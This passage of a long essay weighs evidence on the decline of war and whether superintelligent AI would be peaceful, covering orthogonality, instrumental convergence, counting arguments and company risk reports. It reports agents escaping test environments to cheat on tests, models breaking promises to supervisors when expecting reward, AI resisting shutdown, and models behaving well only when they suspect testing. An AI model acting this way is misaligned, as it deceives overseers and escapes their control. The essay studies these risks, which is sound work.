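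Dividing by population also makes the recent lack of large wars more surprising, because it makes past wars larger relative to recent ones. The table uses Cirillo and Taleb's average gaps between wars and assumes, as before, that wars occur at random at a constant rate.

| Deaths in a war | Average gap, actual deaths | Chance of 60 quiet years | Average gap, deaths scaled to the 2015 population | Chance of 60 quiet years |
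|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million or more | 93 years | 52% | 35 years | 18% |
| 10 million or more | 133 years | 64% | 52 years | 32% |
| 20 million or more | 247 years | 78% | 73 years | 44% |
| 50 million or more | 346 years | 84% | 104 years | 56% |

Even 18% is too high to rule out luck. That figure also assumes that no war in those 60 years reached the scaled threshold, but by high estimates the Vietnam War did, because the world then had only about half as many people.

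Pinker, Spagat and van Weezel prefer rates because they show how likely an ordinary person is to die in a war. The psychologist Robert Epstein objected that, by this logic, Pinker should be content with two million war deaths in a year if the world had nine billion people. A million deaths are no less terrible because more people are alive elsewhere. For extinction risk, the share of humanity that a war kills matters more than the number of deaths, because extinction means that everyone dies. But falling average rates are weak evidence of how close the worst possible war could come to killing everyone.

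All these studies are also limited by their data. Historians often put the total dead in the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in 19th-century China, at 20 million or more. The list that Clauset and others use records about 111,000 battle deaths for the rebellion's second phase and gives no figure for the first, because nobody knows how many died in battle then. A researcher who counts only battle deaths can therefore miss most of the people a war kills. The English historian Henry Buckle wrote in the 1850s, during the rebellion, that war was steadily declining as society progressed.

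### The wars of 2025

Most of these studies stop before 2010, and the years since have been more violent. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's yearly summary, *UCDP* (2026), counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Thirteen of these each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most such conflicts since 1992.

Eight of the 65 conflicts were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) lists them:

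- Russia and Ukraine
- Iran and Israel
- India and Pakistan
- Thailand and Cambodia
- Israel and Syria
- Israel and Yemen
- Afghanistan and Pakistan
- the United States and Britain against Yemen's Houthis

A conflict needs only 25 battle deaths in a year to be included in the count, so a border clash can count as much as the invasion of Ukraine. The war in Ukraine caused at least 94,700 battle deaths in 2025, about 62% of the worldwide total.

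Uppsala University puts the year's deaths from organised violence at about 244,600. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) uses the same data, but its summary gives about 245,000 and its online abstract more than 255,000. The total includes about 153,000 deaths in conflicts involving states and 14,500 in fighting between other groups, such as drug cartels. The remaining 76,500 were civilians whom governments or armed groups deliberately killed, more than five times as many as in 2024. Most of the increase came from massacres in Sudan after a paramilitary force captured the city of El Fasher.

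These numbers will probably change, because the Uppsala project corrects old figures when better information appears. Therése Pettersson, who leads the project, told NPR (2026) that her team usually believes armies when they admit their own losses, but not necessarily when they claim to have killed the enemy.

By Pinker's preferred measure, conflicts involving states killed about 1.9 of every 100,000 people in 2025. That is at least twice the rate of the early 2000s, but less than a tenth of the rate at the height of the Korean War and less than a hundredth of the rate during the Second World War. Rustad reports that these conflicts killed more people in the past five years than in the 20 years before that, so 2025 was not an isolated bad year. The United States and Iran also went to war in 2026.

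None of the eight conflicts was a direct war between great powers, so the long peace in the narrow sense has survived. The broader decline of war looks less secure than when Pinker published his book. The Uppsala researchers partly link the rise to the weakening of the international order that the United States led after 1945, though Pettersson said their data can't show what caused the rise. If they are right, peace depended partly on political arrangements that governments can abandon within a few years. But if 70 quiet years are too few to prove that war has declined, five violent years are also too few to prove a lasting rise.

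### Rarer wars and a worse worst case

Pinker and Taleb disagree less than their tone suggests. Pinker accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst imaginable war has become more destructive. He notes that great-power wars grew steadily deadlier from 1500 to 1945. Cirillo and Taleb observe that a war in ancient Italy could not hurt anyone in Australia, whereas people now have the technology and connections to fight a war that reaches everyone.

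War death tolls have a fat tail, so a deadlier worst case can raise the average number of deaths even if wars become much rarer. Suppose a war as deadly as the Second World War used to happen once a century, for an average of 730,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that great wars have become five times rarer, but that the next one is a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people, in line with Xia and colleagues' estimate for a war between the United States and Russia. The average would rise to 10 million a year, nearly 14 times as many.

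Pinker's case therefore holds up best for everyday violence. Murder rates in Europe have fallen enormously since the Middle Ages, and slavery and public torture, once ordinary institutions, are now crimes almost everywhere. Nobody can yet tell whether great wars have become less likely or people have been lucky since 1945, and a war today could kill far more people than any in the past.

No recorded war has come close to causing human extinction. The deadliest conflict on Cirillo and Taleb's list, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of the world's people over several decades. Any estimate of the chance that a war could kill everyone therefore has to extrapolate far beyond the data. The researcher Stephen Clare, whose figures appear in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, thinks it more likely than not that the risk of war has fallen since 1945. He still puts the chance of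 a war at least as bad as the Second World War this century at about 10%, and of one that causes extinction at about 1%.

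## Would greater intelligence make an AI less violent?

If intelligence itself made people less violent, a superintelligence should be gentler than any human. But laws or trade may have been the cause, and they might not restrain a superintelligence.

Intelligence alone is a poor explanation for the decline in human violence. The fall in European murder rates since the late Middle Ages took about 25 generations, too few for brains to have evolved much. A medieval baby raised today would probably be as peaceful as its classmates. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, Pinker suggests that people learned to reason better, and he cites the steady rise in IQ scores during the 20th century. But most of the fall in European murder rates came before then, and both world wars took place in that century.

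### Law

A state that punishes violence makes attacks less profitable and gives people less reason to strike first out of fear. This works because the state is stronger than anyone it punishes. It could also work on an AI that people could detect and switch off. But a superintelligence stronger than every government would be more like a ruler than a citizen, and rulers whom nobody could punish ordered many of the 20th century's worst massacres. In the Quillette interview *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), Pinker worries that a world government could become totalitarian more easily than a national one because its citizens would have nowhere else to go. The same would be true of an AI that ruled the world.

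Several superintelligences of similar strength might keep laws among themselves, but those laws wouldn't necessarily protect people, just as human laws against murder don't protect cattle.

### Trade

Trade makes other people worth more alive than dead. Pinker says in the interview that Germany could probably conquer Austria or Poland, but has no reason to when it can exchange goods and tourists with them.

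The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage suggests that even a superintelligence could gain from trading with people. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 programs or make 10 repairs, while a person can write one program or make one repair. A repair takes the AI as long as writing ten programs, but takes the person only as long as writing one. If the AI trades five programs for each repair, both sides gain, although the AI is better at both jobs.

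The result assumes that the AI can't take what people have, and it doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because farmers could do more with a tractor than with the animals and the land that fed them. If the land and energy that support a person could instead run machines that did more work, an AI with no other reason to keep people alive would lose by trading with them.

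In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, gives other reasons to expect peace. He argues that killing everyone would be difficult, that a superintelligence would have little to fear from people unless it attacked them, and that the Earth has little to offer compared with the rest of the universe. A patient AI also wouldn't know which of the Earth's resources it might need later, so it would be rational not to destroy them. Gans thinks people still share the planet with mosquitoes because they understand the downsides of wiping out a species.

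These are good reasons to avoid a difficult war, but they weaken as war becomes easier. An AI's first factories would be on Earth, so it would probably use the Earth's resources first, even though the universe is large. To keep its options open, it might need only a few thousand people rather than eight billion. Mosquitoes are also a doubtful example of human restraint, since people have spent more than a century trying to kill the ones that carry disease. Gans accepts that a superintelligence might control people by other means, perhaps without their noticing.

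### Bargaining instead of war

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies a standard model of war to this problem in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Two sides want the same resources. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. By fighting, A can expect

p(1 − d)

of the original total, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect only 1 − d, so a peaceful division could leave both better off. If the sides are equally strong and war would destroy 20%, each expects 40% from fighting, and any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. The model doesn't require the AI to be kind or to share human goals.

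Goldstein nevertheless thinks a war would be relatively likely, because several things could prevent a bargain. The sides might disagree about who would win, since AI capabilities are hard to measure and there have been no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from. If both sides believed they had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect to get 56% by fighting, and no division could give both that much.

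Even with perfect information, people might not trust an AI to keep its word as it grew stronger. They might attack early, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, or the AI might expect this and attack first. The two sides would probably negotiate over whether the AI could improve itself and whether people could switch it off. Self-improvement would strengthen the AI and an off switch would weaken it, so a deal on either would make the problem worse by changing the balance of power that the deal depended on.

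A war with an AI could also be hard to limit. Human enemies often recognise the same stopping points, such as a coastline or a ban on bombing cities. An AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, so people may have nothing equivalent to spare in return for it sparing theirs.

Goldstein limits the model to AIs about as powerful as humanity. He writes that such models don't apply to a much stronger AI, just as they don't apply to "humans who step on ant-hills". The formula shows why. An AI with a 99.9% chance of winning a war that would destroy 1% of the resources would accept peace only if people took no more than about 1.1%. If the resource were land, everyone on Earth would have to share an area about the size of Iran. If the war would destroy nothing, the AI would gain nothing from a bargain. Goldstein's proposals include capping the growth of AI capabilities and letting AI systems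 take part in democratic politics. The cap would help keep AI weak enough that a bargain is still worth making.

### Sympathy and reason

Pinker thinks that novels, newspapers and travel helped people imagine the lives of strangers. Doing so drew on feelings that had evolved for family and friends. An AI without such feelings could read every novel and learn how people behave when they suffer without coming to care about them, and it could use that knowledge to manipulate people, as con artists do.

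In the Quillette interview, Pinker adds that people increasingly share a fate, because problems such as climate change and cybercrime cross borders. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would share part of that fate, but one with robots to do that work would not need breathable air or a good harvest.

The growing influence of women, another of Pinker's causes of declining violence, has no clear equivalent for machines. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) asks why people who fear AI don't expect it to "naturally develop along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to kill anyone. But a machine has no sex, so stereotypes of women are no better a guide to its behaviour than stereotypes of men.

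Reason seems the cause most likely to carry over to an AI. The philosopher Peter Singer compared it to an escalator, because people who start reasoning may go further than they meant to. If I say my interests count for more than yours simply because they are mine, you can say the same about yours. To persuade each other, we need a rule that treats us alike. The same reasoning then applies to foreigners and slaves. Immanuel Kant went further, holding that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence brings that kind of rationality, a superintelligence would be more moral than any human.

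However, a rule that treats people alike matters most to someone who needs to persuade them, and a superintelligence might not need to. Consistency also rules out fewer goals than it seems to. Philosophers often imagine an AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. That goal is consistent, and the AI doesn't even favour itself, because it would turn its own hardware into paperclips if that increased the total. A perfectly moral AI might not side with people either, for instance because it might give far more weight than they do to the animals they eat.

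### Does education improve goals?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, made the best-known recent case for a link between intelligence and good goals in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). He accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips could exist, but thinks it would be hard to create one by accident. He therefore accepts at most a weaker form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent. In his view, education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, and helped to end slavery and emancipate women.

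Aaronson calls the Second World War a civilisation-wide test of the orthogonality thesis. Most of the best scientists and clearest philosophers were on the Allied side, and he thinks the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted such people. He admits exceptions, including the German physicist Werner Heisenberg. He also accepts that the world would be safer if A. Q. Khan, who helped build Pakistan's bomb and spread nuclear technology abroad, had never learned how to do so.

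The Second World War is weak evidence that intelligence produces good morals. Many of the scientists who joined the Allies did so because the Nazis had driven them out of Europe, and the Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union. Eight of the fifteen officials at the Wannsee Conference, where the Nazi government coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates. Aaronson regards most Nazi academics as mediocrities, but even a mediocre academic is usually cleverer than most people. He also names Bertrand Russell as one of the Allies' great philosophers, but in Aaronson (2022), *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker recalls that after the war Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombing unless it submitted to a world government.

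A reader's reply to the essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* offers another explanation of why education improves people. Knowledge helps people achieve their goals, and most people already have some moral goals, such as reducing the suffering of those around them. Learning how slaves live, for example, gives someone a reason to oppose slavery only if they already care about cruelty.

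The same explanation may apply to crime. People with higher IQ scores commit fewer violent crimes on average, but they also tend to have better jobs and more to lose, and nearly all of them have ordinary human feelings. In the Quillette interview, Pinker himself warns against extrapolating from IQ, which measures differences among people, to an AI's powers.

Aaronson has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that he still didn't know whether goals and abilities are independent in a way that matters in practice, but he wanted governments to be more cautious. By September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he thought Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

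### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An agent can use that skill for almost any goal. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search looks for ways to lose. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

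Some philosophers believe that moral facts exist and that a superintelligence would discover them. Bostrom replies that it might plan brilliantly and still be unable to understand those facts, or have other desires strong enough to override them. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be excellent at planning to get what he prefers, and that this kind of skill determines what a powerful AI could do.

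Bostrom's argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, but not that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible from the much stronger claim that all combinations are about equally likely. Bostrom defends only the weaker claim. A contributor to the discussion of *Contra Nora Belrose on orthogonality thesis being trivial* points out that this claim is compatible with any probability of bad goals, from 0 to 1. The probability depends on how people build the AI.

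### Pinker's view of AI

Pinker doesn't expect intelligence to make AI kind. He doesn't fear it because "being smart is not the same as wanting something," which is almost the same as Bostrom's thesis. He thinks people who fear a robot takeover project "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. Despots want power, he argues, because natural selection rewarded competition among their ancestors, and engineers don't need to copy that drive. *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, compares a designed AI to the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

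If Pinker is right, there is less reason to expect a superintelligence to hate people or enjoy ruling them, but also less reason to expect it to care whether they live. Reasoning could make people less violent because natural selection had already given them some concern for others, which a machine would have to get from somewhere else. In his 2022 debate with Aaronson, Pinker lists "the well-being of loved ones" among the goals that evolution built into humans.

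The charge that people who worry about AI are projecting alpha-male psychology onto it also doesn't address their main argument. An AI might want resources and protection from shutdown without any love of power, because they help with almost any goal.

Pinker expects engineers to make AI safe by building in safeguards and testing each system, as they do with cars and table saws. He also argues in Popular Science that a truly intelligent machine would balance several goals and understand what people meant by an instruction, so it wouldn't flood a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. But an AI could understand what people meant without being motivated to do it.

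In a 2023 Quillette interview, Pinker accepts that engineers cannot read the goals of a neural network, and hopes for hybrid systems whose goals they could inspect. The most capable systems in 2026 are still neural networks that nobody fully understands. His argument for staying calm therefore depends on better methods than AI companies now have.

### How people treat weaker species

One reason to fear a more capable species is that humans have domesticated or exterminated many less intelligent animals, and technologically advanced societies have enslaved or killed people in less advanced ones. Popular Science rejects this argument because human motives came from natural selection and an AI's need not. That is a fair objection to predicting an AI's behavior from human behavior, but it doesn't support the idea that more capable agents are generally gentler, since the main evidence for that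 idea also comes from humans.

Violence has declined mostly among beings who could vote, trade, argue or fight back. In the *Steven Pinker* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Pinker counts driving other animals to extinction among the things humans have managed to do. The Polynesian settlers of New Zealand wiped out the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, within about two centuries. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s. Over the same decades, a person's risk of dying in battle fell.

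However, human concern can extend to creatures with no power to demand it. Many countries now have laws against cruelty to animals, and most have stopped commercial whaling. This concern seems to extend more easily when people have to give up little. By the time governments agreed to stop whaling, whalers had already killed most of the large whales and industry had found substitutes for whale oil. People who depended on a superintelligence's concern would be safest if it had to give up little to protect them.

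In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) argues that Bostrom's examples show that people could do little to stop a superintelligence that formed the goal of killing everyone, but not that it would form this goal. The distinction is sound, but an AI could kill people without having that goal, as builders kill the ants on their site.

### Averages and worst cases

Even if more intelligent minds were usually more peaceful, an average would be the wrong measure of the danger. Suppose each newly built superintelligence had a 99% chance of being harmless. If companies built 100 with independent goals, the chance that at least one would be dangerous is

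1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Human societies contain dangerous people too, but one person is rarely much stronger than the neighbours, so the peaceful majority can usually stop a killer. Dictators do far more harm because they command other people, and their power ends if enough of those people refuse to obey.

Peaceful AIs might restrain a dangerous one in the same way, if it didn't gain a large lead. But companies usually run many copies of one system rather than 100 different ones. If the copies shared the same goals, the chance that any were dangerous would be only 1%, but if one were, all 100 would be, and there would be no peaceful majority to restrain them. Unlike a dictator, who has to persuade or frighten soldiers into obeying, a dangerous AI might have copies that already agree with it.

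### Learning values from human writing

AI could acquire good values for reasons that have little to do with its intelligence. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, much of which expresses praise or blame or explains what people care about. Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that ratings of 464 moral scenarios by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, closely matched people's average ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. After this initial training on text, companies train their models further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests.

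This differs from Bostrom's 2012 expectation that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Aaronson points out that one could describe ChatGPT's goal as being friendly and helpful, as predicting the next piece of text, or as both. He thinks future AIs may also have partial or changeable goals, as people do, rather than pursue one goal regardless of the consequences.

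If models absorb human sympathies from human writing, the things that made people less violent over time might have the same effect on AIs. For example, arguments about fairness could influence an AI that already cared about others. But human writing also contains revenge, conquest and contempt for outsiders, and a model can predict people's moral judgements without sharing them.

In 2019, OpenAI researchers were training a small language model to write text that people would rate highly, but a mistake in their code reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write fluent English that was always sexually explicit. It used what it had learned about people's preferences to do the opposite of what they wanted.

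The agents that escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 had learned from a great deal of human writing, which would have included many statements that breaking into other people's computers is wrong. Aaronson wrote in August that they had broken in only to cheat on their developers' tests, not to pursue strange goals of their own. Nobody died, but the agents' knowledge of the rules hadn't stopped them from breaking in.

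## How far can an AI's goals be predicted?

When people call a superintelligence unpredictable, they may mean any of three things:

- Nobody knows which goals its training will produce.
- Nobody can foresee what it will do to achieve a goal, even if they know the goal.
- Nobody can tell from its behaviour in familiar situations how it will behave in new ones.

An AI can learn an unintended goal that becomes visible only in a new situation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin in a video game, but it learned to run to the right instead. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so both goals produced the same behaviour. The researchers saw the difference only when they moved the coin and the AI ran past it.

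### The chess comparison

Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with Stockfish is about methods. Anyone who could predict all of Stockfish's moves could play as well as Stockfish, so a weaker player cannot do it. The result is much easier to predict. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A player 400 points behind can expect about 0.09 points, and a player 800 points behind about 0.01. The formula needs no information about the moves.

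Predicting the winner of a chess game requires ratings, which are based on the results of earlier games. Humanity has had no contests with a superintelligence on which to base a rating. Chess players also know that Stockfish is trying to win, because its programmers chose that goal. If it might be trying to lose, nobody could predict the winner from its strength.

So the comparison shows at most that a superintelligence would probably achieve its goals, and those goals might be good for people. Patients can't predict most of what a surgeon will do during an operation, but they usually benefit from the surgeon's skill.

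Not knowing an AI's goals isn't a reason to expect harm. Someone who knows nothing about them might divide possible goals into harmful and harmless, treat the two groups as equally likely, and put the chance of harm at 50%. Someone else might do the same with three groups: goals that favour people, oppose them or ignore them. If an AI that ignored people would also harm them, the chance becomes 67%. Both people know equally little, and their answers differ only because they grouped the goals differently.

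People who fear superintelligence rely on two further arguments to conclude that an AI with unknown goals would be dangerous. One is that very different goals would lead to the same dangerous behaviour. The other is that few possible goals include human survival.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. Without special precautions, it would resist people who tried to switch it off, and would gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. The reasoning goes like this:

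1. An agent with a goal chooses actions according to how much they help to achieve it.
2. It will usually achieve less if someone switches it off or changes its goal. Omohundro imagined an arsonist who alters a book-loving AI so that it enjoys burning books. The AI would want to prevent this, because it judges the change by the goal it has now.
3. More knowledge, better technology and more resources help with almost any goal.
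4. So agents with very different goals have reasons to protect themselves, keep their goals, improve their abilities and acquire resources.
5. People can switch an AI off, and they use land and energy that it could use. Unless its goals give enough weight to people, it has a reason to take away their power.

If this is right, people can predict something important about an AI without knowing its goals. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that could best achieve its goal by sacrificing itself. An AI would also have little use for extra power if its goal were easy to satisfy or concerned only the next few minutes.

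Alexander Turner and colleagues gave part of the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In a simplified version, an AI comes to a fork. One path leads to shutdown, and the other leads to a choice among n different outcomes. If its goal gives every outcome, including shutdown, a random score, then shutdown has the highest score with probability

1 ÷ (n + 1).

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, in certain environments, avoiding shutdown is the best strategy for most possible goals. For example, if an AI could reach shutdown or any of 99 other outcomes, and a random goal were equally likely to favor each one, the AI would avoid shutdown under 99% of goals. But companies don't choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept shutdown. Turner later argued that people should not use the theorem to predict how trained networks will behave.

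Grace disputes the first step. The argument works best for an agent that takes every opportunity to increase the score its goal assigns to the world, and no real system can do all the calculation this would require. At the other extreme, a thermostat pushes a room towards 20°C without planning how to secure its power supply. Grace thinks there could be many useful systems between these extremes, such as an AI that makes sensible plans to increase a shop's profits but never considers taking over the country. Customers might prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

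Some theorists expect an AI with inconsistent preferences to correct them until it pursues a single goal efficiently, because inconsistency is wasteful. Grace replies that corrections can fail. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular.

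*The Hot Mess of AI*, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in February 2026, tested whether AI models fail in consistent ways by running them many times on the same tasks. A model with a consistent wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction, while a confused model's failures should vary from run to run. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the more their failures varied, and larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones.

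This is evidence against a carefully planned takeover by the systems the researchers tested. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, because a system that lost track of its purpose could not outperform thousands of experts on a project lasting years. Companies also have a commercial reason to remove such confusion, since it makes agents worse at long tasks. Grace's point about rule-following shops still holds, because a system can work consistently without wanting to control everything that could affect it.

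The economist Bryan Caplan accepted instrumental convergence in a 2016 blog exchange with Yudkowsky, but saw little reason to worry. Yudkowsky had written that AIs are "not automatically nice". Caplan answered that no person, group or species is automatically nice, and that Yudkowsky needed the stronger premise that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He found this plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, which scared him no more than existing un-nice governments did.

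To find out where they disagreed, Yudkowsky asked Caplan whether he thought that an AI devoted to paperclips would be harmless even if it were smarter than people, that it would never become much smarter than people, or that nobody would build one by accident. A reader named John added that Caplan had already accepted an argument implying that dangerous AIs would be easy to make by accident.

John's reply holds only if an accidental goal would usually benefit from unlimited resources and give no weight to people. Instrumental convergence explains why such a goal would be dangerous, but not how often training would produce one, so Caplan was right to ask for a probability.

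### The counting argument

People need breathable air, mild temperatures, farmland and clean water. Very few of the goals a mind could have require preserving these things. A powerful AI that rearranged the world to suit some other goal would eventually destroy them. So if training produces a more or less random goal, that goal will almost certainly lead to everyone's death.

Companies try to train AIs to have goals that people would like, so training doesn't select goals at random. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that goals close to the intended ones could still be disastrous because human values are fragile. For instance, an AI that shared every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with endless repetitions of one pleasant moment.

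Grace answers that leaving out a value is a mistake a person might make when writing a list from memory. A child drawing a face may forget the nose, but an AI trained on thousands of photographs almost never does. An AI that learned values from many examples might also get them roughly right. People's values differ, so an AI's values could differ somewhat from any one person's without being worse than a stranger's. Grace says the argument therefore depends on how far an AI's values are likely to be from human ones and how far is too far, and that nobody knows the second.

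An AI can generate faces that look right without having learned exactly what a face is. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that image-recognition networks would classify confidently. They found pictures that looked like static or abstract patterns to people, but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence. The networks were good at recognising ordinary photographs but badly wrong about these optimised images. A superintelligence that searched the world for whatever best satisfied its learned values might find similar errors in them. It would be less likely to find them if it used those values only to choose among ordinary actions.

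The best-known criticism of counting arguments is Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They mainly disputed the claim that training would produce AIs that only pretended to have good goals, because so many different goals would give an AI a reason to pretend. They argued that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything.

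Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs and now sees 100 new pictures. It could label them in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, and only about one in 65 quadrillion of those ways gets at least 90 pictures right. Trained networks routinely do this well because training strongly favours some possibilities over others. Someone who treated all the possibilities as equally likely would wrongly expect the network to fail.

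Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted the programs a network could be running, giving more weight to simpler ones. This weighting explains why networks recognise cats, since a simple rule about cats fits the pictures better than a long list of exceptions. It could still favour bad goals if they were simpler than the goals developers intended.

Belrose and Pope's example refutes the crudest version of the argument. Hubinger's reply shows that bad goals are still possible, but not how likely they are, because no one can yet calculate how simple a goal is for a network to represent.

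People might also survive under an AI that doesn't share all human values. Many more possible goals give people a little weight than put them first, and Christiano has argued that an AI that cared about people even slightly could keep them alive, because doing so would take only a tiny share of the resources of a civilisation that had a whole solar system to use. The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light.

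Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that a superintelligence would not spare humanity just because doing so would take a tiny share of its resources. Someone with $170 billion won't send a stranger $77, though that is about the same fraction of their wealth as the Earth's share of the Sun's output. The AI would have to care at least a little, and about living people rather than something that merely resembles them. Learning from human writing gives some reason to expect a little concern, but nobody has shown that it would last through further training, or while the AI's industry was still confined to the Earth.

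### What does training teach a model to want?

After a language model has learned from text, companies improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As with the coin in the video game, its behavior doesn't show which it learned as long as both lead to the same actions.

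Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to separate what a model's grader rewards from what OpenAI's leaders value. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise to a supervisor.

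The researchers used documents because a model might not believe a strange claim in its instructions, or might recognise it as a test. They compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
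|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke the promise about as often before it saw any of the documents as it did in the 87% case, so the documents had not taught it to be dishonest. It became honest when it expected a reward for honesty.

In 14 other coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. Their preferences between authorities that did no grading changed much less. In gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, the average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught the model to cheat on tests.

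A model that seeks rewards has no obvious reason to hurt anyone, and its behaviour may be easy to predict when there is a grader. The danger is in situations without a reliable grader, where, as Højmark and colleagues point out, nothing would tie the model's behaviour to its developers' intentions. An AI powerful enough to take over the grading process might do so, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking it back. This would be instrumental convergence caused by an ordinary training method rather than a random goal.

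The study doesn't show that any model would go that far. It also can't distinguish a model whose final goal is approval from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the models that the public uses. But safety training may not work well on this problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, leaving no error for training to correct.

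Many researchers still think current models have mostly good values. Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most were "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, would want after full reflection over what an ordinary person would, but he remained very worried about future models. His view fits Grace's suggestion that training can get close to human values, but it is an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

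### An outside review of one company's evidence

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It judges that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment affecting all their behaviour without anyone noticing is "very unlikely". It also expects monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm a misaligned model might otherwise do.

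Four weaker judgements support the conclusion of "very unlikely", including one from experience with earlier models and one from tests of the new ones. Each alone supports "unlikely" at most. Together they can support a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could make more than one of them misleading. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations and says its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

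METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mostly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training good goals. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

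The review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though METR says the company removed nothing and no conclusion changed. The review is reassuring about the models of mid-2026, but that reassurance depends on their limited capability, so almost none of it applies to a superintelligence.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure whether increasingly powerful AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies report the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training made the models behave better or only do better on the tests.

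### Looking inside the network

If behaviour can't reveal a model's goals, researchers might find them by examining the network itself, an approach called interpretability. A network represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, which nobody can read directly.

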